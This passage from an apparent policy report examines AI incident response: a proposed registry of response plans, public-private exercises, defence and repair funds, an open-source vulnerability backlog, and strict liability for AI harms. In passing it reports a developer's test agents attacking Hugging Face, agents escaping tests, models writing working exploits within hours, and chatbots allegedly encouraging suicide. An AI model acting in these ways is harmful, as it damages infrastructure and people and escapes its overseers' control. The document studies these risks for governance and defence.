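These results support Mengesha's argument less than the paper suggests. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg cite earlier research in which uncertainty about the consequences made no difference. Mengesha also attributes the collapse to doubt about what others will do. But in the versions with a wide range, a player does better by refusing to buy expensive chips even when certain that everyone else will buy theirs. The students could see one another's pledges in every version, and many broke them anyway.

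Sharing plans is more likely to help when everyone wants the same result and needs to know who will do what, such as who telephones the hospitals. Getting companies to pay for standby engineers is harder because each would prefer the others to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that such cases need enforcement, and point to the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

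Cooperation should be easier for AI companies than for these students, because there are only a few leading developers, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can fine them. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested repeated dealings with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, players paid towards a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240 and could see what the others had paid. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. They cooperated more after this warning, though not reliably. A vaguer warning of $84 to $156 did not increase cooperation. AI companies are unlikely to get even a warning that vague about how much readiness is enough.

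Barrett and Dannenberg's formula includes the size of each player's own loss but not the number of players, so having only a few companies does not help by itself. The companies may be in a worse position than the students, because every student in a failed group lost €15, while a developer may lose little when a hospital's records disappear. If each student bore only €5 of the loss, the switch would come at about 5.3 chips, and cooperation should fail even with a range of 145 to 155. But readiness often has no threshold. A repair team that reaches one more hospital does some good even if it does not reach the rest.

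### Lessons from disease, nuclear accidents and infrastructure

Mengesha takes three arrangements from other fields as models. One is the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if its officials judge that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Each country also keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any time.

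This system worked badly during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Guinea reported its outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. A similar rule for AI would need to specify what the recipient of a report must do, and by when.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale gives countries a common way to rate how serious an event is, so a regulator can understand a rating from abroad without learning how the other country describes its accidents. The scale runs from level 1 to level 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Early ratings can still be wrong. Japanese officials first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began. They had little reliable information from the damaged reactors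 in the first days. AI developers may be just as uncertain in the first hours of an incident, so the other parties should treat an early rating as provisional and prepare for a worse one.

In the United States, each infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals and the Treasury for banks. This makes clear which agency brings companies together and gives the companies a regular place to exchange information. Responsibility was less clear in May 2021, when criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried much of the East Coast's fuel. The Transportation Security Administration oversaw pipeline security, but the White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the response. The acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency, which heard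 about the attack from the FBI.

A general-purpose model could make this confusion worse, because criminals could use it to attack hospitals, banks and pipelines on the same day. Mengesha also cautions that AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks or reactor accidents, and that the systems for those emergencies developed over decades. Governments would have to set up a similar system for AI before they had much experience of AI emergencies.

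### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, a collection of plans that a public authority would keep. It would work in five steps:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of scenarios and the rules for judging plans.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in a standard form. Each plan names the event that would trigger action, the action itself and the resources behind it.
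3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and duplicated work, and suggests changes.
4. Companies with good plans receive benefits, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. Those with weak plans face closer audits. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.
5. Participants rehearse the plans, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

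The authority could begin with a much smaller version. Mengesha's minimum version consists of a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. One country, two allied countries or a single industry could start, provided their procedures were compatible enough to join up later.

The filing below is an invented example for a developer whose model helps attackers exploit hospital software.

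| Item | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Attackers use the model to exploit a flaw in software that stores patients' records. No fix exists yet. |
| Trigger | Within 72 hours, two unconnected accounts obtain working attack code for the same hospital product; or a hospital reports an attack and the developer's logs link it to the model. |
| First hour | The duty security manager suspends the accounts, saves the logs and calls the software's maker and the health department. |
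| Within 4 hours | The developer blocks requests for attack code against the product. Its cloud partner does the same on its own copy of the model. |
| Within 24 hours | The developer gives the software's maker the details of the flaw, and gives the health department signs of a break-in that hospitals can search for. |
| If attacks continue | The head of security limits the model's cybersecurity functions to approved defenders. A deputy decides if the head doesn't answer within 30 minutes. |
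| Resources | Four engineers on call at all times, and ten specialists who can work with the software's maker for two weeks. |
| Needed from others | The health department's list of hospitals that use the product, and a night-time telephone number at the software's maker. |
| Rehearsal | A joint drill every six months. At the last one, the cloud partner took seven hours to apply the block. |
| End | The developer lifts the limits once hospitals have installed the fix and an outside tester has checked the model. |

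Suppose the health department's filing shows that the department expects to get the list of hospitals from the software's maker, but the maker sells through other firms and has no such list. Each plan looks complete by itself, but anyone who reads all three will see that nobody knows which hospitals to warn. The department could then compile the list before an attack. The failed drill is also useful because the cloud partner can fix the problem it revealed while no hospital is in danger.

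The filing's restrictions would not stop attackers who run a downloaded copy of the model, though the developer's specialists could still help with the repair.

### Objections to the registry

A company might file a plan that it has neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this, and also warns that participants may mistake a completed filing for real preparation. Requiring companies to post bonds would make it expensive to break their commitments. But if a company loses its bond only when it ignores a trigger it chose itself, it has a reason to choose one that will rarely be met, so reviewers would have to judge the triggers as well as the actions. Unannounced drills would be harder to fake. For example, an official could telephone the duty manager at three in the morning and ask to see a planned restriction applied to a test copy of the model.

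Sharing plans also makes it harder to keep the triggers secret from attackers. Mengesha proposes publishing the scenarios widely but limiting the plans to the authority and the organisations that need them. The registry would still hold details of many companies' weak points in one place, making it attractive to foreign spies. The authority could reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the exact triggers to itself. The software's maker needs to know who will call and what help to expect, but not that two accounts set off the alarm.

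Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals. If three leading developers agreed to withdraw their models together, their customers might accuse them of conspiring to limit supply. Exchanging technical warnings is less risky. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Plans to restrict a product are more sensitive, since they can reveal what a company will do in the market. A registry avoids part of the problem if each company files with a public authority and makes no agreement with its competitors, but the legal risk would return if the authority showed companies their rivals' plans and they all adjusted to match. Getting clearance from competition regulators first would be safest.

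A real emergency may also not match any of the planned scenarios. Mengesha admits that the scenarios could be too narrow to cover new dangers or too broad to prepare for. Companies may press the panel to leave out scenarios that would be costly for them, and agencies may want to add some that would extend their powers. A panel working in June 2026 might have planned for criminals attacking Hugging Face but not for a developer's own test agents doing it. Still, a list of night-time contacts and an agreement to share logs would have been useful in both cases. Some drills should therefore use events from outside the registry to test which parts of the plans still work.

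Mengesha answers the complaint that nobody could force companies to comply by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This argument is reasonable for contacts and drills, because they cost little and participants can improve them as they go. It is less convincing for expensive commitments, where the experiments give good reason to expect broken pledges.

### Shared plans and exercises by late 2026

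The closest existing arrangements are exercises and voluntary guidance, many of them American. In June 2024, CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented emergency without touching real systems. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise helped officials and companies work out whom to contact in each other's organizations.

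A second exercise brought in infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. They and the AI companies tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. CISA released the finished playbook in January 2025 and promised regular updates. The playbook is a guide to voluntary information sharing and does not commit developers to restricting a model. That November, the think tank CNAS (2025) still described the government as trying to catch up with a handful of companies that held most of the technical expertise.

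The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, which more than 400 people joined. NIST then planned to update its main incident response guide and set up a group that might run further tabletop exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for developers. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The practices include shutting down unwanted activity, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies also recommend drills and severity scores, and they define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, according to National Law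 Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These recommendations cover several things Mengesha found missing, including a shared vocabulary.

The guidance deals mainly with agents that act without instructions during training and testing. Its definition of an incident covers events like the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the hospital scenario, because there the criminals tell the model what to do. The agencies say that companies already using such agents may apply the practices too, but this does not change the definition. For attacks by people who misuse a model, CISA issued separate advice to defenders on 3 December about containing intrusions that involve AI agents, as reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

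Preparation in other countries is also uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and there were clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. The assessment may have missed plans that governments keep secret.

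The US government may turn part of its voluntary system into law. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials and outside advisers, has 120 days to report to him. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

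Companies are rehearsing their responses in private. OpenAI has confirmed that its teams work through possible emergencies, and executives at several developers have discussed how the public and politicians would react to a major incident, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. The scenarios include agents escaping from a test and a cyberattack that cuts off power or water. A developer can practise its own decisions this way, but it can't find out whether a warning would reach a water company in time unless that company takes part.

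## Money set aside for repair and defence

A response plan that names engineers to help repair a hospital's software also needs money to pay them. If the developer starts looking for that money only after an attack, the hospital may wait weeks for help. The developer can prevent this with a ring-fenced fund, which is money set aside in advance that can be spent only on a stated purpose.

Most of the money that AI companies promised in 2026 was for defending software against attack. Much of it was for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and change. Banks, hospitals and power companies rely on this software, yet many of its maintainers are volunteers. A model that finds thousands of flaws in their code creates a lot of unpaid work for them.

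### Five tests of a fund

The examples in this table are invented.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | "We will pay $20 million" | "We will pay up to $20 million" |
| Stated purpose | Repairing flaws in software that hospitals use | Supporting the technology community |
| Independent custodian | A foundation holds the money and chooses the recipients | The developer approves each grant and can stop at any time |
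| Cash or credits | Cash, which can pay wages | Usage credits, which buy only the developer's own models |
| Commitment before release | The foundation has the money before any outsider has the model | The developer announces the money after maintainers complain |

A custodian protects the fund from changes in the developer's priorities. The developer may cut its grants in a bad year, but it can't take back money that a foundation already holds. Timing also matters because a foundation may need months to hire engineers, while reports of flaws can arrive within days of a release. Credits may be useful, but they fail the fourth test because a volunteer can't pay living expenses with them during unpaid leave to fix a flaw.

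General philanthropy isn't tied to a particular release, so a company that pays for malaria research this year can pay for school computers next year without breaking a promise. The amount a company gives through a marketing discount depends on what customers buy. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue, its service for common defensive work, at half the commercial price. A town facing a bill of $40,000 at full price would still have to find $20,000, and would get nothing if it couldn't.

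### What companies committed in 2026

In March, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced a pool of grants funded by Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic added more money through Project Glasswing in April and described a further fund in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The largest sum came in September with OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit affiliated with the company, also has a programme on AI resilience.

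| Commitment | Amount | Form | Who controls it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation pool, 17 March | $12.5m | Grants | Two programmes within the Linux Foundation | Three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview |
| Glasswing donations, 7 April | $4m | Cash | The Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation | Same day as the announcement of Mythos Preview |
| Glasswing credits, 7 April | Up to $100m | Credits | Anthropic | Same day as the announcement of Mythos Preview |
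| Defender Advantage Fund, 21 August | $35m | Credits | Anthropic | Four months after Glasswing began |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, 3 September | $1bn | Subsidised access, training and support | OpenAI | Same day as the launch of Astra |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme | None given on its home page | Support for technical projects | OpenAI Foundation | Not tied to a release |

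The Linux Foundation's pool comes closest to passing all five tests. Two of the foundation's security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers sort and fix the flaws that automated tools report. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, so it had experience making such grants. The donors committed the money before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but they did not tie it to any model.

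The pool is small, however. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects. If the two programmes divided the $12.5 million equally among those projects, each project would get about $18,400, enough to pay an engineer earning $200,000 a year for just over a month.

Glasswing consisted mostly of credits. Anthropic gave $2.5 million in cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects. If participants use all $100 million in credits, cash makes up $4 million of the $104 million total, or 3.8 per cent. The $2.5 million may overlap with the March pool, since Anthropic donated to that pool and the money went to the same two programmes, but neither announcement makes this clear.

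Glasswing's timing is also weaker than its launch date suggests. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the money, and giving a model to a few vetted organisations is a form of release. Anthropic did make the public commitment before it offered a model of similar ability to ordinary customers.

Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview after the credits run out at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. At these prices, the $100 million in credits buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Searching for flaws involves much more reading than writing. If a scan reads ten tokens for each one it writes, every million output tokens costs $375 including the reading, and the credits buy about 267 billion output tokens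 and 2.7 trillion input tokens.

The $100 million in credits would cover a huge amount of scanning, but that figure is what a customer would pay. Running the model probably costs Anthropic less, and unused credits cost it nothing. In cash, $100 million would pay 500 engineers for a year at $200,000 each, while the $4 million in donations would pay 20.

The Defender Advantage Fund has a fixed amount and clear purposes. Anthropic wants recipients to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, and redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. But the fund pays in credits and has no independent custodian. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), the fund also keeps Anthropic's scanning service free for maintainers, so part of it may pay for Anthropic's own work.

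OpenAI's $1 billion is more than seven times Anthropic's two sets of credits combined. OpenAI is prioritising water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The announcement also covers training and technical support but doesn't break down the total, so outsiders can't tell how much will pay for people's time.

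OpenAI wants defenders to use the whole amount within six months, an average of about $167 million a month. The urgency makes sense if attacks are about to increase, but a utility with one security engineer may struggle to use the offer that quickly. There may also be nothing left for a utility attacked in the seventh month. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Astra on the same day, so the money gave defenders no head start on the new model.

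The OpenAI Foundation says its resilience programme supports practical technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That purpose could cover much work unrelated to any release, so the programme is closer to general philanthropy than to a ring-fenced fund.

### What has reached the recipients

These commitments total about $1.15 billion, but the clearest evidence of payment covers only Glasswing's $4 million in donations. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) confirmed its $1.5 million on the day Anthropic announced it, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* acknowledges the other $2.5 million. Apache plans to spend its share on build systems, security processes, project services and community support. This spending will help keep its projects running, but it is much broader than fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview finds.

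The use of credits is harder to track. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had given credits to open-source security foundations, but it did not say how many the foundations had used. It also promised to name the first recipients of the Defender Advantage Fund in the following weeks. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI said utilities used the help to review code, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, without interrupting the water supply. It did not say how much they used.

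Organisations have to apply for a share of the $1 billion, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. To show that the money is reaching defenders, OpenAI could publish the value of the credits they have used and the number of flaws they have fixed.

### The repair backlog

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures for 22 May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post that copied them to a mailing list for security specialists. The figures for 2 November come from Anthropic (2026).

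| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, yet the backlog tripled, because new reports arrived much faster than patches:

new backlog = old backlog + new reports − new patches

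or 1,499 + 3,491 − 532, which comes to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. They would have had to work more than six times as fast just to keep the backlog from growing. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws altogether, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog at the same pace.

The backlog is only a rough measure of danger. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those may be wrong. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw doesn't matter, for instance because the code it affects rarely runs. Many reports were also recent, which left their recipients little time to act.

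Far more possible flaws are still awaiting review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November there were 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises the flaws that look most serious.

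As a rough estimate, if checking and fixing one flaw takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, clearing the backlog of 4,458 would cost about $8.9 million, less than the Linux Foundation's pool. But another year of reports at the same pace would add about $15.5 million, and the pool also has to cover flaws that other companies and researchers report. Even with enough money, it takes time to find someone who knows an old piece of code well enough to change it safely.

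### Why finding outran repair

Models quickly became good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, the best models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic. A company can also run many copies of a model at once. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, said in June that the rate of security reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had doubled in a year.

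Repair still depends on a small number of people. A maintainer has to read the report, reproduce the fault and judge how serious it is. The maintainer then has to change the code without breaking programs that rely on it, test the change and release a new version. A hospital that uses the software has to install that version, and Anthropic's count of patches doesn't show how many users have done so.

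Flaws also wait in a queue before they are reported to maintainers. Anthropic sends many of its candidate flaws to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one and write a report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates, and some may have reached maintainers directly. Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

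Companies have more to gain from finding flaws than from helping to fix them, because a developer can use thousands of discoveries to show how capable its model is, while a patch that prevents an attack attracts little notice. The Atlantic Council asks developers not to treat open-source projects as test beds or use discoveries as leverage for business contracts. It expects efforts to fail if they focus on disclosure and ignore whether a project has the means to respond. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

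### OSS Scanner and unreviewed reports

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers of open-source projects skip the queue for human review. Maintainers apply through GitHub with a description of their project and an isolated test environment that has no internet access. The service scans their project at regular intervals and sends them reports that nobody at Anthropic or its partner firms has checked. The reports explain each suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it.

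Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of an early version of the scanner. Professional security testers examined 97 findings, from 48 projects, that the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic concluded that 85 met its usual standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. This is a good result, but it provides little evidence about less serious findings, and maintainers still have to spend time recognising duplicates.

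Duplicates have been a larger problem outside the test. Before the launch, Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Infobae. By 2 November its count of direct reports had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated one another, along with some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers may already have spent time on the extra reports.

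Some maintainers find the raw reports valuable. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but considered Anthropic's as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. He especially liked reports that included a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw at once. Anthropic accepts that the scanner can exaggerate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against. For example, a model might flag a program for running any command its user types, even if that is the program's purpose.

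Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a scanning service built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Other projects can keep receiving only reviewed reports, and a project that joins can pause the scans or leave. These limits are sensible, but they mean the scanner does least for the projects with the longest backlogs. In projects that join, maintainers take over checking reports from Anthropic's reviewers.

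### A shorter deadline for disclosure

Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for new reports under coordinated disclosure from 1 January 2027. The table combines the terms of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with the earlier limits from Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

| Limit | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
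|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argues that the old limits rested on two assumptions that no longer hold. One was that people would write fixes at human speed, but models can now help. The other was that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. As more companies and criminals get capable models, a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days.

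Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of finding a secret flaw. If the new deadline persuades a maintainer to release a fix on day 30 instead of day 90, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the fix falls from about 36 per cent to about 14 per cent. But if the maintainer can't finish before day 60 under either deadline, publishing on day 30 gives attackers a month to exploit the flaw. Had it stayed secret, the chance of an attacker finding it during that month would have been only about 14 per cent.

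Attackers could use the month to write exploits. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Publishing a flaw also lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature, but a small clinic may have nobody who reads the notices.

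Maintainers who are making progress can ask Anthropic for another 14 days, and the company will agree on a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or in the internet's technical standards. It will suggest a patch where it can. The new deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings.

The backlog suggests that many maintainers will still miss a 30-day deadline. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those flaws, 967 would still have been open after more than five months, minus any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or removed as duplicates. Anthropic hasn't always enforced its old 90-day deadline either. It was still holding back serious reports that had passed that deadline, and it is giving the maintainers 30 more days before publishing them.

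Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but the 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report. If a project can handle five reports a month and Anthropic has found 60 flaws, the last ones will wait nearly a year before the deadline starts. An attacker with a similar model could find them during that time. A shorter deadline therefore does little for such a project unless somebody also helps it fix flaws faster.

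### Credits, cash and paid hours

Credits can increase that number, because the models that find flaws can also help fix them. They can draft a patch, test it and write an exploit to show whether the flaw was real. Stormy Peters of Amazon Web Services argues that the models creating these challenges can also solve them, through better tools and automation. A developer can also give large amounts more easily as credits, since running a model probably costs it less than the list price. Credits also let volunteers who would never have bought access use a powerful model for free.

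But credits don't give the volunteer more time. Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every patch from Claude Security, its commercial scanning product, and maintainers have good reason to be equally careful with a patch for software that runs on millions of machines.

The invented example below shows how the two kinds of help combine. A project receives 20 valid reports a week, and its only maintainer has 10 hours a week to deal with them. Fixing a flaw takes five hours by hand or two with a model's help. A cash grant pays for an engineer who adds 40 hours a week.

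| Help | Hours available | Hours per flaw | Flaws fixed each week | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 | +18 |
| Credits | 10 | 2 | 5 | +15 |
| Cash | 50 | 5 | 10 | +10 |
| Credits and cash | 50 | 2 | 25 | −5 |

Projects need both cash and model credits. Together they multiply the number of repairs, because an engineer paid with the cash can also use the model. Credits are worth most to projects that already have paid staff, and much less to those that depend on one person working in the evenings. The 2026 commitments contain far more credits than cash, so they probably favour the better-staffed projects.

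Credits can also make a project dependent on the company that gives them. Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* offers maintainers and contributors a free subscription for six months, and OpenAI expects defenders to use up its billion in about the same time. Once that support runs out, a project that has built its testing and patching around one company's model may have to pay, find another donor or rebuild its tools. It can't spend leftover credits on a competitor's model. A developer could reduce this problem by funding open tools that work with any model, or by guaranteeing access for several years.

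Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, warned in March that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He welcomed OpenSSF's role because it had people who could help maintainers sort through reports. In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a security response team that critical open-source projects can share, with about 20 founding members including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A shared team can help projects that lack the work or money to employ their own security engineer.

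AI companies use open-source software themselves, so they would benefit from paying for such teams. The Atlantic Council cites an attack on an open-source package that affected a developer tool at OpenAI in April 2026. A developer that gave a shared team both cash and credits and let an independent foundation run it would meet most of the five tests, but to meet the last one it would have to do this before its next release.

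## Paying the people and firms that are harmed

Repair money pays to fix what a release has broken or exposed, while compensation pays people for their losses. Suppose attackers use a model to lock a clinic's records, forcing it to close for nine days. A repair fund could pay an engineer to restore the records and fix the flaw. The clinic would still have lost nine days' income, and a patient might have spent those days in pain, waiting for an operation. Most of the money developers promised in 2026 was for defence and repair, so the clinic and the patient would have to seek payment from the developer, an insurer or a compensation scheme.

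### Negligence and strict liability

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the loss. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the tiger hurts, however careful the owner was.

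The choice between negligence and strict liability affects what a company does as well as who pays. Suppose a developer can earn $3 million from a risky test that would cause outsiders an average of $5 million in harm, even with every reasonable precaution. A developer that takes those precautions owes nothing under negligence, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $5 million to earn $3 million, so it cancels the test.

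Strict liability can also stop activities whose benefits exceed their harms. If the same test also saves outside defenders $4 million, it produces $7 million in benefits and $5 million in harm. The developer would still cancel the test, because it would have to pay for all the harm but would receive only $3 million of the benefits.

### The argument that advanced AI is ultrahazardous

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that they call ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes adding advanced AI to them. His argument has four steps:

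1. Some activities carry a significant risk of serious harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. For example, blasting with dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected.
2. People who carry out such activities have to pay for the resulting harm, whether or not they were at fault.
3. Advanced models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and their safeguards will always be imperfect. Some risk to digital infrastructure therefore remains after every precaution.
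4. Advanced AI is therefore ultrahazardous, and those responsible for it should pay for the harm without proof of fault.

Porcaro adds that judges and juries would no longer have to use cutting-edge research to work out what a reasonable developer would have done. The prospect of large payments would also encourage companies to build better safeguards.

The third step is the weakest, because almost every activity leaves some risk. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the remaining risk must be highly significant and the activity must not be in common use. Driving kills many people but is too common to qualify, and chatbots are in common use too. Few companies run hundreds of agents that can exploit software flaws, so the argument is stronger for a developer's cyber tests than for an ordinary chatbot.

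Porcaro concedes that courts have also traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm. Stolen data and lost income may not be enough, though an attack that disabled hospital equipment would come closer to meeting that test. He suggests that state legislatures could extend the rule.

The attack on Hugging Face, which Porcaro considers a perfect example, provides little support for his third step. He describes a test with few safeguards, and some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). If better isolation would have prevented the attack, the case doesn't show that the risk remains despite reasonable care. Hugging Face might have been able to win an ordinary negligence suit.

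Strict liability would not cover every harm from a model's use. It normally applies only to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable for damage from flying rock, but not for an ordinary collision between its lorry and a cyclist. By the same reasoning, a developer might be strictly liable when its AI agents break into a computer system, but not when its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

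Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so he too would not necessarily place the whole burden on the developer. The victim could collect the full amount from either the host or the user. If a criminal with no money used a hosted model to attack the clinic, the clinic could collect everything from the host.

### Proving causation

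Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to prove causation. A criminal may have used two models, a published exploit and a stolen password. The developers may hold the only logs that show how much each model contributed.

A clinic would be unlikely to manage the analysis of such evidence on its own. Even Hugging Face, a company full of AI specialists, found it difficult. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attackers' code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. TechSpot reported that Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 actions.

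Causation is even harder to prove for psychological harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued frontier developers in November 2025, claiming that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Even with the full record of a conversation, a family may be unable to show what would have happened without that conversation.

Legislators can make causation easier to prove. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can no longer blame its own agents, but it can still argue that its model did not contribute to the loss. Under a stronger rule, courts would presume that the model contributed if its logs showed that it had written the exploit, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

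Courts can also divide responsibility among companies. A woman with cancer, whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, couldn't identify which company had made it. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from several manufacturers according to their market shares. Under such a rule, an AI developer with 30 per cent of the market would pay 30 per cent of the damages. The rule would be less fair for AI because the DES manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas some AI models are much more dangerous than others.

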